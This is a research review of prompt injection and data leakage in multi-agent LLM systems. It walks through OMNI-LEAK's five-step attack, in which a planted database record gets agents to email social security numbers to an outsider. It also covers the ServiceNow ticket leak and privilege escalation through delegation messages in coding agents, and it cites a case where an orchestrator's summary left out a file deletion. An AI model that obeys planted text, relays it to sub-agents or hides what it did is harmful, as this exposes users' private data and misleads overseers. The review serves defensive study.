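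Kachuee and colleagues' system, MAS-Guard, reduced leaks on GPT-5.6 Terra from 23.1% to 5.0%. The developer describes what each agent may receive and send, and a separate model checks messages against that description. In one scenario, an assistant sent a colleague a draft letter containing a social security number and asked it to remember the number. MAS-Guard blocked the message, and the agents still completed the task. In another scenario, which involved no attack, MAS-Guard blocked a request that contained only permitted fields.

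The descriptions in this test listed the permitted and forbidden fields and included information about the attacks. In the release task, the company would have to write such descriptions itself. It could easily forbid the registry key in every message, but it would also have to explain, clearly enough for a model to apply, which references to the flaw the release-notes writer may see.

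## A poisoned database record that makes agents send out secrets: OMNI-LEAK

Attacks barely changed how often the AgentLeak agents shared too much, but planted text can determine what leaves a system and who receives it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small office system with working access control. A single piece of text in a database record still made its agents email a list of social security numbers to an outsider.

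### How the leak happens

The orchestrator in this system has two sub-agents. A database agent turns plain English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and an email agent writes and sends messages. The database has a public table that includes the departments of a company's employees and a private table that contains their social security numbers.

Only privileged users have access to the private table. When anyone else uses the system, the database agent cannot read that table or even find out that it exists. Indirect questions of the kind JustAsk uses would therefore get an outsider nowhere, so the attacker waits for someone with access to use the system:

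1. The attacker puts the planted text into a field of the public table that holds a department name.
2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the poisoned record while looking for the answer.
3. The database agent treats the planted text as an instruction and looks up the social security numbers, which this user has the right to see.
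4. Its return message gives the orchestrator the numbers, along with a request to send them to a certain email address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the list to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues do not specify how the attacker completes the first step. A junior employee might be allowed to add records, or a customer might submit a complaint that the company's software automatically adds to the database.

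Neither sub-agent knows about the other, which should limit the damage that one compromised agent can do. The attack gets around this because the planted text only tells the database agent to have its user forward the list. That user is the orchestrator, which knows about the email agent.

### The confused deputy

Every access check in this attack gave the correct result. The database agent opened the private table for a user who was allowed to read it, and sending email is the email agent's job. The checks covered whether the user could read the table, but not who had written the text that led to the query.

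Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

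Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare gave it the right to write to the directory, and the user gave it the right to write the debugging output, but the compiler could not specify which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

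In OMNI-LEAK, the question about Mark would come with a capability for only the public table, so the database agent could not open the private one. But some part of the system would first have to work out which tables each question requires.

The two cases also differ in who lacks the necessary rights. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent has access to a resource and the user does not. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent uses its own access to the personnel database to get them. OMNI-LEAK does not fit this definition, because the user is allowed to see the private table and only the attacker who planted the text is not. The usual fix for the salary case is to make the agent act with the user's rights, but this was already in place in OMNI-LEAK and did not help.

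David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses "confused deputy" more broadly, to mean any privileged program that acts for a less privileged attacker. This definition covers both cases. He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but not a language model, because a model does not inherently separate instructions from data.

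David C therefore recommends limiting the damage, and cites the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the database agent would lose access to the private table as soon as it read a record that a customer could have written. But the rule would also block legitimate questions that need both tables. CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems, allow finer distinctions by labelling data.

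Surapani and colleagues also point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic, unlike those of the compiler in Hardy's case. The compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, but an agent may ignore the same planted text many times before following it.

### A similar leak in ServiceNow

AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated a similar attack on Now Assist, the agent feature of the business software ServiceNow. A user who could not read other people's support tickets created a ticket containing planted text. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one. The two agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, so the attacker could read them without the agents sending an email.

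By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, and agents on the same channel can call each other. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. The company told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November.

AppOmni's demonstration shows that the pattern can occur in a commercial product under that product's default grouping of agents. AppOmni gives no success rate, and it sells a product that monitors agents. It recommends requiring a person to approve privileged actions and putting agents with different jobs in separate teams so that a harmless agent cannot call a powerful one.

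The company in the release task could have the same problem with its bug reports. Anyone can file a public report, but only employees can read private reports about security flaws. If the engineer asked how many reports were open, a sub-agent with the engineer's access would read public reports filed by strangers. Text in one of those reports could lead the sub-agent to copy the description of a flaw from a private report into a public reply.

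### How often the agents leaked

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, using three databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table. They wrote ten attacks, each in two versions. In one, the attacker knows the names of the private table and its columns and can include the exact database command. In the other, the attacker has to describe the data in ordinary words.

OMNI-LEAK combined every attack with five harmless questions and ran each combination ten times, or 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of queries per leak for the small, medium and large databases, in that order.

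| Model | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 / 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 / 17 / 9 | 18 / 20 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 / 17 / 18 | 42 / 34 / 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 / no leaks / no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The paper's appendix gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini on the largest database, but this does not change the order of the models.

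Hiding the table names did little to protect GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1 leaked only about a third to a half as often when the attacker did not know them. Naik and colleagues nonetheless conclude that hiding the names offers little protection. The size of the database had no consistent effect on how often the agents leaked, but each successful attack sent out the whole list of social security numbers, whether it held 5, 20 or 100.

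The attacks also varied widely around these averages. Some presented the theft as a step that the agent had to complete before answering, some as an audit rule, and some as a required format for the answer. One combined all three. When written without knowledge of the table names, this combined attack needed only 10 to 17 queries per leak against GPT-4.1, compared with 34 to 56 for the average attack. An attacker who found the right wording for a particular model could therefore do much better than the averages in the table. The figures for the combined attack are rough because each comes from only 50 runs.

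The attack sometimes disrupts the user's request. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when the database contained no planted text, but only 62% to 78% when it did. A wrong answer might make a user suspicious, but the agents may have leaked data even when the answer is correct.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case where a user asked for Python programming advice from a local web page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent read the page and deleted the file. A second, which was supposed to verify the first one's work, followed the same instruction. The orchestrator's final answer summarised the page but did not mention the deletion.

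### A strong orchestrator with weaker sub-agents

A company might use its best model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as sub-agents. Naik and colleagues tested this arrangement with Claude Sonnet 4, the model that had resisted every attack, and GPT-4.1 mini, the most vulnerable.

| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Queries per leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two of six tests; no leaks in the others |

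When all the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, the system leaked once in every 4 to 9 queries, so using Claude as the orchestrator made leaks rarer but did not come close to preventing them. Naik and colleagues attribute the remaining leaks to the message the sub-agent sent back to the orchestrator. In that message, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. Claude had often identified the original text as suspicious when it read the database itself, but as the orchestrator it received only the sub-agent's request to forward a list.

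This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving Claude the original text in the return message. Claude might have trusted any request from a sub-agent, however it was worded.

Related evidence comes from coding agents that summarise long conversations to save space. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) planted an instruction not to touch a certain folder in a tool's output, had the agent summarise the conversation, and gave the summary to a fresh agent. When that agent was given a task that required editing a file in the folder, it avoided the file in 92% of cases, compared with 98% when the user had given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. The summary had kept the instruction but not its source. The same can happen when a sub-agent reports back to the orchestrator, and text that the orchestrator passes to a sub-agent can gain authority from being in the delegation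 message.

A filter that checks only what the user types would miss OMNI-LEAK, because the user's question is harmless. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks carried in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in its tests, and that filters at the system's edge never inspect those messages. A filter on return messages would have to recognise the paraphrase, which Claude failed to do. It would be more likely to recognise the social security numbers, since the attacker needs them intact, unless the attacker also planted an instruction for the database agent to disguise them.

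### Why results for one agent may not apply to several

Claude Sonnet 4 did leak in systems without an email agent. Naik and colleagues tested two of these, the database agent alone and the database agent with an orchestrator. Neither could send email, so the planted text told the agent to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. When the attacker knew the table names, Claude leaked once in every 10 to 15 queries with the database agent alone and once in every 9 to 12 with an orchestrator.

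Both the arrangement and the attacker's goal had changed, and the change of goal may have mattered more. In the email tests, Claude's database agent called the planted text malicious and ignored it. In one of the copying tests, it treated almost the same wording as a real obstacle and looked for another way to answer the question. Naik and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the model to recognise phishing, which often involves suspicious email addresses, but they did not test this.

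Comparing the two copying arrangements is fairer because the attacker has the same goal in both. The next table shows the number of queries per leak for the small, medium and large databases when the attacker did not know the table names.

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 / 25 / 42 | 8 / 10 / 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 / 30 / 39 | 24 / 41 / 62 |
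| GPT-4.1 | 167 / 250 / 167 | 42 / 46 / 63 |
| o4-mini | 250 / 250 / no leaks | 225 / 500 / 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | 78 / 450 / 500 |

Adding an orchestrator made GPT-4.1 leak roughly three to five times as often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less on the two larger databases. Claude went from no leaks to a few. Many of these figures rest on a handful of leaks, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, a developer who had tested only the database agent could not have predicted the results for the system with an orchestrator.

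Even in a single agent, a model's resistance to planted text depends on where the text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. They put the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. In 44.9% of model pairs, the model that was safer when the text was in the output was less safe when it was in the description.

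### How rare leaks add up

A leak rate of one in 500 may sound acceptable, but the planted text stays in the database until someone removes it, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose 100 employees each ask one question a day for five days, for a total of 500 questions. If each question has an independent 1 in 500 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

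or 63%. After three weeks of five working days, it is about 95%. At GPT-4.1's lowest leak rate in the email tests, one in 56, the chance is already about 83% after the first day.

This calculation assumes that every question makes the database agent read the poisoned record. Naik and colleagues chose five questions that would do this, such as one asking for a list of all departments. If only one question in ten involved the record, the chance of a leak after five days would fall to about 10%.

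The leak rate is also uncertain. In the email tests, the one-in-500 rate comes from a single leak by o4-mini. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Claude leaked nothing in 3,000 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would give the same company a 39% chance of a leak within five days.

An attack that often works is likely to succeed within a few attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that the most effective type of attack succeeded about half the time. From this, it estimates an 86% chance of success within three attempts and 99.6% within ten. A warning in the prompt lowered the ten-attempt figure only to 99.4%. These figures can't be generalized to larger models, but a small reduction in each attempt's success rate does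 little to stop an attacker who can keep trying.

### Newer models and defences

Naik and colleagues mainly studied one kind of system, a personnel database with an email agent, and all the models they tested date from 2025. In a small preliminary test with the database agent alone, patient and payment records also leaked. They recommend checking text before it enters the database, filtering messages between agents and alerting a person to suspicious activity, but they did not test any defences.

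Kachuee and colleagues later rebuilt the system with new attacks and newer models. They scored each run from 0 (no exposed data) to 1 (a complete leak), so their averages are not directly comparable with the earlier leak rates. Without added protection, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.1%, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B was also hard to attack. Grok 4.3 averaged 16.3%, which their MAS-Guard filter reduced to 0.1%.

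Some defences also interfered with legitimate requests. Grok 4.3 completed 87.4% of these without protection and 88.8% with MAS-Guard, but only 49.4% with ToolSafe, which checks tool calls, and 22.0% with AgentDoG, which reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions. In one test on GPT-5.6 Terra, a user asked for five employees' departments and wanted them emailed to the company's auditors. A later version of AgentDoG blocked the message containing the departments, so the email agent told the auditors that the data was unavailable.

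Some current models may resist planted text less well than GPT-5.6 Terra did. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% of AgentDojo scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% with Qwen3.6-35B. Developers may well choose smaller models like these for sub-agents, and the tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini suggest that a stronger orchestrator would not reliably catch what the sub-agents pass on.

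## Training models to rank instructions by source

The planted text in OMNI-LEAK reached the database agent inside a record that the agent had looked up. A model that never followed instructions in retrieved records would have answered the question about Mark's department and ignored the rest. Developers try to produce this behaviour through instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. This training makes agents harder to hijack, but it does less for confidentiality because an agent can leak information without disobeying any instruction.

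### How the training works

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2024. They ranked system messages first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools. OpenAI later added a rank between the system and the user for developers, who build applications on its models.

The training data consists mainly of conversations in which a lower-ranking source asks for something that a higher-ranking one forbids. For example, the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for it. The desired response is a refusal, and fine-tuning makes it more likely. The data also has to include requests that don't conflict with higher-ranking instructions, or the model would learn to ignore users altogether. Wallace and colleagues trained on both kinds, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026).

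That paper uses a newer variant, preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same conversation. The researchers take two instructions for processing a text and run a short program for each to produce a response that follows it. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

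Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the goal of the training precisely. *B*₀ is the set of all possible responses, and *C*ᵢ is the set that source *i* would accept, counting from the highest rank down. After each source, the set of permitted responses becomes

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, or stays at *B*ᵢ₋₁ if the two sets have nothing in common

A lower-ranking source can therefore narrow the set of permitted responses but never widen it. Suppose the company in the release task forbids the writer to include the registry key in the release notes. The user then narrows the set further by asking for fewer than 200 words, and the model may give any response that meets both instructions. If a web page then contains an instruction to include the key, no permitted response can follow it, so the model should ignore that instruction.

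### OpenAI's IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built the IH-Challenge dataset from simple tasks that a short Python program can grade. Because the tasks are simple, a failure usually means that the model mishandled the conflict between instructions. Grading by a program is also harder to game than grading by a language model.

Each task has a high-ranking message, such as an order never to reveal the PIN 2878, and a gap for a lower-ranking one. A second model without safety guardrails writes an attack to fill the gap, tries it on the model in training, and revises it using the grader's verdict, within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass the grader's check. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder attacks.

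A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing every request that mentions a password. The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. When the researchers left them out, the average score for avoiding needless refusals was 83.1% instead of 95.0%.

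They trained GPT-5 Mini on the dataset. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of instruction ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
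| Answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score on the injection test was measured on a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the finished version, and the attacker's success rate began low but gradually climbed. They then hired 127 people to attack the models by hand, offering a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. These people succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response for violations, reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1%.

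Attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, and only 0.4% of those attempts succeeded. The difference between 0.4% and 11.7% shows how much persistence helps an attacker. The training also made people like the model's ordinary answers slightly less.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for messages between agents

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should rank instructions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and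 found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has five ranks: OpenAI's fixed rules, system messages, developers, users, and guidelines that the context alone can override. A level called "No Authority" comes below these and covers tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. A model should ignore instructions in such material unless a higher-ranking source has delegated authority to it.

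This covers messages returned to the orchestrator as tool output. The orchestrator can use the code editor's test results, but it should not publish the package just because the code editor asks it to. But if the engineer has told the orchestrator to follow the code editor's recommendations, the same request carries some of the engineer's authority.

When an orchestrator delegates a task to a sub-agent, the rank of its message depends on the message's label, which the application sets. OpenAI uses the user label for input from end users and as a "catch-all" for other data. A delegation message labeled this way has a user's authority, so the sub-agent should follow it unless it conflicts with the sub-agent's own system prompt. A developer can therefore rank a secrecy rule above the orchestrator's requests by putting it in that prompt.

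The revised Spec also has a new rule for orchestrators. According to Mowshowitz, a model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. If the orchestrator may not post the description of the flaw online, it should not ask the web researcher to post it either. The Spec's rules are goals for the models' behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

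Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. In Claude Code, the harness marks messages returned by sub-agents as lacking the user's authority, so the system does not rely on character alone to handle them.

### More sources than ranks

The code editor in the release task could receive instructions from the model's maker, the company's system prompt, a project file, the orchestrator, a tool's description and another sub-agent. Models usually learn fewer than five ranks, so some of these six sources must share a rank even if the company trusts them to different degrees. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a finer ranking that first appears in the prompt.

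The researchers numbered each instruction and told the model that the lowest number takes priority. They assigned the numbers at random, and a high-priority instruction could appear anywhere in the text. They put all the conflicting instructions in the same message, so the model could not rely on the ranking of sources it had learned in training.

The benchmark has 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, the model receives 12 instructions across up to 12 ranks about code style, such as whether to indent by two spaces or four. On average, six of the instructions take precedence over those they conflict with. To pass, the code has to work and follow all the instructions that take precedence. The other 426 tasks use instructions from 46 real agents, with up to seven ranks. None of the tasks contains an attack.

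Even the best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. Accuracy fell as the number of ranks rose. In the coding tasks, the researchers could add conflicts without changing how many instructions the model had to follow, so having more instructions to follow does not fully explain the decline. Changing only the format in which the ranks were written also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by over 8%.

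The strict scoring makes the models look worse at ranking than they are. If a model followed each of six winning instructions 87% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would follow all six in only about 43% of tasks. Models with low scores may therefore still choose the right instruction most of the time. But a single mistake is enough to leak a secret, so a company should be wary of relying on a long list of ranks to protect its secrets.

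Numbered ranks would also need protection against forgery. An attacker could write the number 1 next to an instruction in a web page, and the harness would have to remove the number before the model read the page. Zhang and colleagues assume that the harness assigns the ranks correctly and deliberately left attacks out of their tests.

### Where reasoning models fail

Many current models write out their reasoning before they respond. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used this reasoning to find the first error in each failure. A model may overlook one of two conflicting instructions, or recognize both and choose the wrong one. It may also choose correctly in its reasoning and then write a response that violates that choice.

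The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested each model at three conversation lengths, using 541 conflicts over matters such as word counts and required words, and 1,860 over safety, including attempts to extract a protected string, at each length. To lengthen a conversation, they inserted four or eight harmless exchanges between the two conflicting messages.

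Longer conversations generally led to more failures, and the reasons differed between models. In short conversations, Qwen usually noticed both formatting instructions but followed the wrong one. As conversations grew longer, it more often overlooked the higher-ranking instruction. Qwen failed the safety tests more often than the other two models, again mainly because it made the wrong decision. Claude had few safety failures, and most of them came after correct reasoning.

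In one failure of this last kind, an indirect request led the model to break an explicit secrecy rule. The system message contained a secret access code and an instruction not to include it in a response. The user asked for pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning included a note that the access code must not appear, but the pseudocode it then wrote contained the code. Kariyappa and Suh caution that written reasoning is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not an infallible record.

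In a separate test, the researchers told Gemma to answer only in English and later asked for a response in French. Gemma followed the English-only rule 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange, and never after eight. Yet when asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether a response violated one, it was almost always right.

This is a reason to give sub-agents fresh contexts. A new sub-agent starts with its rules and its task close together, while an orchestrator's rules get farther from its latest messages as the conversation grows. A forked sub-agent inherits that long conversation. The test added chat rather than files and command output, so the effect in a coding session could be larger or smaller.

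Kariyappa and Suh based two fixes on Gemma's ability to spot conflicts, neither of which needs further training. In the first, a second copy of the model checks the conversation for conflicts while the main copy writes its response. If it finds one, the system discards the unfinished response, adds a warning and starts again. In the second, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if it breaks a rule. This review adds time to every request, but it can catch violations whatever their cause, including those that occur when a draft contradicts the model's own reasoning.

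The better of the two repairs reduced violations of formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Gemma succeeded 3.69% of the time without a repair and never with one.

Guo and colleagues had less success with similar additions. Several of these additions helped the original GPT-5 Mini, but on the trained version they added little protection and caused a larger loss of ability, and some made the model easier to attack. The monitor clearly helped the trained model only against attackers who could adapt. A company should therefore test such a check on the model it uses.

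### Whether ranking instructions keeps secrets

Even a model that ranked every instruction perfectly could leak information, because the ranking only excludes responses that some source has forbidden. If no source has forbidden an answer that reveals too much, the model can give it instead of a more careful one without breaking a rule.

Suppose the only secrecy rules in the release task are that no agent may reveal the registry key and that the code editor may not reveal its system prompt.

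| Situation | Conflict with a higher-ranking instruction? | Result with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the web researcher to send its notes to a stranger | Yes, with the task it was given | It ignores the page |
| The orchestrator asks the code editor for its system prompt | Yes, with the secrecy rule | It refuses |
| The orchestrator asks the code editor to translate its instructions into French | Yes, but the model has to recognise it | It refuses if it sees that a translation reveals the prompt |
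| A contributor asks the code editor which file it last changed | No | It answers |
| The orchestrator explains the flaw while asking the web researcher about publishing rules | No | The flaw is disclosed |

The last two rows match cases in which agents leaked information without disobeying any instruction. The leaks occurred through combined answers in Patil and colleagues' scenarios and through delegation messages in AgentLeak. Better ranking would not have changed a delegation message that no instruction prohibited.

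Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, studied the opposite case, in which agents had an explicit order to keep a secret. They define a leak by exact text. For a secret string *s* and the agent's successive outputs *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, a leak occurs if

*s* ⊆ *a*ᵢ for at least one output *a*ᵢ that the attacker can see

where the symbol ⊆ means that the secret appears somewhere in the output. This avoids disputes over what counts as sensitive, but it misses a paraphrase. Evertz and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since an agent that cannot protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect less clearly defined information.

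Researchers built ten agents from six 2024 models and gave them simulated email, notes, calendar and cloud storage, with a secret in one entry. Each of the 2,000 versions of the system prompt forbade the agent to disclose confidential information under any circumstances. The attacker planted text in one of the tools using 14 methods, including translation and imitating the markers that separate text from different sources. All ten agents leaked the secret to at least one method. Added defences, such as a classifier for suspicious input, reduced leaks by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 but did not eliminate them in any agent tested.

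Two further experiments compared models with no tools to models with one tool. The secret was in the system prompt in the first and in the tool in the second.

| Model | Attacks that worked without tools | Attacks that worked with one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 63.0% |

The larger model leaked more in both settings. Evertz and colleagues suggest that its better command of language makes it more responsive to sophisticated attacks. For example, the attack with imitated markers worked 27.3 times as often on the larger model as on the smaller one. Such an attack interferes with ranking because the model depends on those markers to identify an instruction's source.

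Evertz and colleagues also conclude that tools increase leakage "even in the absence of an attacker". Their experiment does not support this, because every trial with a single tool used an attack. They asked the models without tools 100 harmless questions each, such as whether they liked pineapple on pizza, and saw no leaks, but a model has no reason to mention a secret key when answering a question like that. Testing for over-sharing would have required ordinary tasks that are easier to explain or complete if the agent mentions the secret.

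In these experiments, the agents failed to obey a high-ranking instruction. Better instruction-hierarchy training should reduce such failures, and newer models have had more of it. The results do not show how often the agents would have leaked when no instructions conflicted.

### Secrecy as a high-ranking rule

Developers can use the system prompt to forbid a model from revealing the description of the flaw. Every request for it then conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and a well-trained model should refuse. IH-Challenge includes tasks about PINs, passwords, hidden system prompts and personal information. Guo and colleagues also tested a tutoring scenario in which the developer's instructions contain the answer to a maths problem and the user tries to extract it. GPT-5 Mini protected the answer in 97% of cases before training and 99% afterwards.

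The tutoring test, however, accepts hints as long as the model does not give the final answer, and a few hints about a security flaw could be enough for an attacker. A program can also check whether a response contains the number 2878 much more easily than whether it reveals how a flaw works. Guo and colleagues' training did carry over to tasks that no simple program can grade. For instance, when the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Training on exact secrets might therefore help to protect secrets that can be paraphrased, but this would need to be tested separately.

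An orchestrator's secrecy rules must also depend on the recipient. "Never reveal the PIN" applies to everyone, but the description of the flaw must reach the code editor and nobody else. The orchestrator's model must apply that distinction in every delegation message it writes. Such instructions protected one private wish well in *Trilemma*, but they had little effect on AgentLeak's internal messages or on extraction in the JustAsk study.

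A broader definition of conflict would cover some cases that explicit rules miss. Kariyappa and Suh count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what a higher-ranking source has authorised, even if nobody has prohibited it. The engineer authorised a question about publishing rules, so an orchestrator that added a description of the flaw would create a conflict. OpenAI's revised Model Spec moves in a similar direction. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now describes its highest-ranking rules partly as a protection against "exposing private personal information", and its new guidance on using context includes not revealing private information.

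Under this approach, the model has to judge what a task requires, a judgment the models in AgentLeak often got wrong. A rule about personal information also would not cover the security flaw or the registry key, so the company would still have to write its own rules for those.

The company would also have to give the rules to every agent that receives the secret. If only the orchestrator's system prompt forbids discussing the flaw, the code editor receives the description without the prohibition. If another agent then asks about the flaw, the code editor can repeat the description without violating any instruction in its context.

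## Text that gains authority when it is passed to a sub-agent

Ranking instructions by source protects a system only if all text is labeled correctly, and delegation can mislabel it. When an orchestrator copies a sentence from a file or web page into its message, the sub-agent receives that sentence with the rank of a user's instruction. The system can then carry out a stranger's instruction even though each model followed its ranking correctly.

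### How text rises in rank

He and colleagues call this instruction privilege escalation. On their scale of tool, user and system levels, *P*(*c*) is the level at which a piece of text *c* first enters the agent, and *P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) is the level the harness gives it in a later context. Escalation occurs when

*P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) > *P*(*c*)

Suppose that in the release task, the orchestrator reads the instructions that come with an archive library the package uses. A stranger has added a line telling developers to upload their test results to a public website. The orchestrator reads the line as tool output, so *P*(*c*) is the tool level. It then asks the code editor to fix the flaw, run the tests and upload the results. The harness labels this request as a user message, which raises *P*ₕₐᵣ(*c*) to the user level. The code editor cannot tell that the engineer never asked for the upload. If it has network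 access, it publishes test results that show how the flaw works.

It is debatable whether the orchestrator has broken its own ranking. Tool output has no authority of its own, but an engineer who wants the tests run usually wants the agent to follow the library's instructions for running them. No higher-ranking instruction forbids the upload, so a model that checks only for conflicting instructions would find none.

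The label on the delegation message is genuine, unlike in attacks that imitate the markers between messages, so training a model to recognise forged markers does not help.

The definition covers harmless cases, such as a delegation message that repeats a library's advice on formatting code. It also misses some dangerous ones, because it depends on where text first enters and not on who wrote it. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code placed recent commit messages at the system level. An outside contributor may have written one of those messages, but the definition misses it because text that starts at the highest level can't gain authority.

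### Tests on six coding agents

He et al. tested six coding harnesses, each with a different model. The agents had to set up a simple to-do list application from an attacker-controlled repository. Four of the 13 attack objectives concerned confidentiality: stealing a service's key, stealing data from a logged-in session, copying data from a remote machine, and sending a fraudulent password-reset email. The others included deleting a database and giving the attacker control of the machine. The harmful code was in plain text, so an agent that inspected it could recognise what it did.

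For comparison, the researchers tried three known attack methods that leave the planted text at the tool level, allowing up to ten attempts for each objective. The table shows the results for agents that could act without permission checks.

| Harness and model | Objectives reached at the tool level | Objectives reached through delegation | Success once delegated | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
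| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 96.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 96.2% | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 96.2% | 72.5% |

For the four confidentiality objectives, the attack succeeded in 2 of the 24 combinations of harness and objective when its text was at the tool level, and at least once in each of the 24 when it went through delegation.

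Automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks an agent's actions, did not prevent the attacks, because the reviewer could also mistake a delegated task for the user's own request.

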